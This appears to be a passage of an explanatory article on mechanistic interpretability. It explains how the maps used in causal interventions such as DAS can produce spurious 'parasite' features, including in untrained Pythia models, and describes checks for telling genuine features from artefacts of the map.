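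To make the network pass this test, a researcher can number its four activation vectors from 1 to 4 and use each vector's number for both of its new coordinates. "Man" becomes (1, 1), "woman" (2, 2), "men" (3, 3) and "women" (4, 4). Copying the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives (2, 1). No subject has these coordinates, so the researcher can choose which activation vector they stand for, and picks one that makes the network output "are". Copying from "men" gives (3, 1). "Men" and "man" have the same gender, so the researcher assigns (3, 1) a vector that makes the network output "is".

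Infinitely many activation vectors lead the network to each verb, so the researcher's map can give each of the 12 mixed pairs its own suitable vector. All the swaps now work because the map contains the expected answers, even though the network never compares genders.

With a linear map, a researcher can't choose the coordinates of each mixture of vectors separately, because the coordinates the map gives to a few vectors also determine those of all their sums and multiples.

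### High scores in untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in which Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two comparisons have the same result, using a reversible network as the map. Each step of the reversible network changes one half of a vector by an amount computed from the other half, so the step can be undone exactly.

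Swapping the results of the two comparisons with linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with the non-linear map it worked almost perfectly in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map gave the expected answer in over 80 per cent of swaps.

They also gave Pythia models the two-name task that Makelov and colleagues used with GPT-2, and again swapped the order of the names. The non-linear map scored almost perfectly in untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also worked fairly well in the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model did not start learning the task until around step 3,000.

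A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly tracked the model's accuracy during training. This seems to favour a linear account of the feature, but Sutter and colleagues had no formal justification for preferring it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

Linear methods can miss features that a model stores non-linearly, while unrestricted methods can find features the model doesn't have. So far, the risk of missing features seems smaller for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a feature non-linearly and using it, though the circular representations of days and months need more than one dimension. This is only modestly reassuring,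 because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

### Linear maps can invent features too

Requiring the map to be linear doesn't remove the second risk. In a later paper, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made the gender of a subject control the number of a verb in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The intervention was meant to keep "is" after "The man next to the counter" but change it to "are" after "The woman next to the counter". English has no such rule, so the model shouldn't have a feature for it.

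Their map first rotates the vector and then applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to two of its coordinates. The experimenter swaps one of the resulting coordinates. The difference from an ordinary one-dimensional swap is that the swap can now read the feature along one direction, u, and write it along another, v:

new vector = f(b) + (f(s)·u − f(b)·u)v, with u·v = 1.

Suppose the first entry of the activation vector is −1 for men and 1 for women, and the second is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "Man" is then (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). Take u = (1, 1) and v = (0, 1). The dot product with u is −2 for "man" and 0 for "woman". A swap that gives "man" the value for "woman" by moving it along v adds 2 to the second entry, which produces (−1, 1), a plural man. An ordinary swap, which measures and changes the activation along the same direction, can raise the second entry to 0 at most, halfway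 to plural.

Measured by CausalGym's log odds-ratio, ordinary one-dimensional DAS had some effect, but the more flexible map had a much stronger effect on held-out sentences. The researchers call the result a parasite feature because it joins two directions that have unrelated roles in the model. The interventions that Makelov and colleagues criticised also combined two directions, but one of those was normally inactive, whereas here the model uses the number direction in ordinary sentences.

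A parasite feature is harder to spot when the hypothesis is plausible. *Parasite Features* gives the example of the carried one in addition, which DAS controlled only partly in the MIB benchmark. The more flexible map controlled it much better in Llama-3.1-8B. But deleting the two dimensions the map used only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.1 per cent after deleting random pairs of dimensions. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but the result suggests that Llama doesn't need those two dimensions to add.

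### Telling a feature from an artefact of the map

One way to reduce these risks is to prefer the simplest map that works. Researchers had the same debate about probes but, as Sutter and colleagues point out, never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Reporting results for several kinds of map is still useful. For the names task, simpler maps began to work as Pythia's training progressed, but results from the eight-layer map did not show this change at all.

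Another check is to test the map on inputs it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's score dropped sharply, as one would expect if the map had stored answers for particular inputs, as in the example with four subjects. Parasite features can still pass this test, because gender and number directions also work in new sentences.

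Comparing the trained model with an untrained one catches maps that can do the task on their own, but it may miss parasite features, since these can depend on a direction that the model learned for another purpose. An untrained model has no reliable direction for verb number, so gender would probably fail to control the verb there, and the trained model's result would look genuine.

Parasite features are easier to detect when we look at where the original sentences' activations lie. *Parasite Features* moved activation vectors to points across the plane that the map had found and recorded the model's predictions. The activations for "man" and "woman" sentences were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the prediction changed from singular to plural along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where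 the model predicts singular and plural verbs, respectively.

The task in which gender determines verb number could also serve as a control for other grammatical experiments. Unlike a control with arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give", it uses outputs that the model can already switch between. If a method can make gender determine verb number, its success with a more plausible feature needs further support, such as a deletion test.
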